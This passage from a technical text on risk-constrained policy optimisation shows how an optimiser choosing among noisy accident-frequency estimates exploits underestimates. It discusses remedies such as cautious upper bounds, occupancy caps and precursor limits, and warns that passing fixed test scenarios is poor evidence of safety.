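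Suppose a plant has 20 production modes that earn the same reward, and each would cause a 1,000-death accident 0.001 times a year if run continuously. The plant also has a safe mode that earns less. The limit for such accidents is 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so a correct model would allow the dangerous modes for a combined 1% of the time. The actual model's estimates have independent errors, normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The solver picks the mode with the lowest of the 20 estimates, which is typically about 74 times too low, so it runs that mode for about 74% of the time. The modelled frequency meets the limit, but the real frequency is about 74 times the limit.

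The same search adds little error where data are plentiful. If records fix the frequency of single-death accidents to within about 10%, the lowest of 20 estimates is typically too low by a factor of only 1.2. The excess is therefore largest at the accident sizes where nobody can observe it. Differences in reward between the modes would weaken the effect, because the solver would no longer choose by risk alone. If all the estimates shared the same error, the search would not increase it, but the error would remain.

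A designer can use a cautious upper estimate in each limit. Multiplying every estimate by 100, which is two standard deviations, would cut the time spent in the chosen mode to about 0.7% and bring the real frequency to about three quarters of the limit. This works only if the designer knows how large the errors tend to be. Another option is to cap the time the policy spends in conditions with little real operating experience. This cap is linear in the occupancy measure, so it fits into the same linear program. In the example, a cap of 1% on all 20 modes together would keep the plant within the limit whatever the model's errors, because the true frequency is 0.001 a year. Modes with a higher true frequency would need a lower cap.

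The designer can also limit accident precursors, which happen often enough to count. Evans attributes 23 of the 81 train accidents to trains that passed signals at danger, and a railway can check within a few years whether it meets a limit on such events. That limit would not have covered the other 58 accidents, and a policy optimised under it could shift risk to accidents like those. Arief and colleagues similarly note that a developer can design a car to pass fixed test scenarios without making it safe elsewhere. Good results on scenarios used in training are therefore poor evidence that a policy meets the F-N line.
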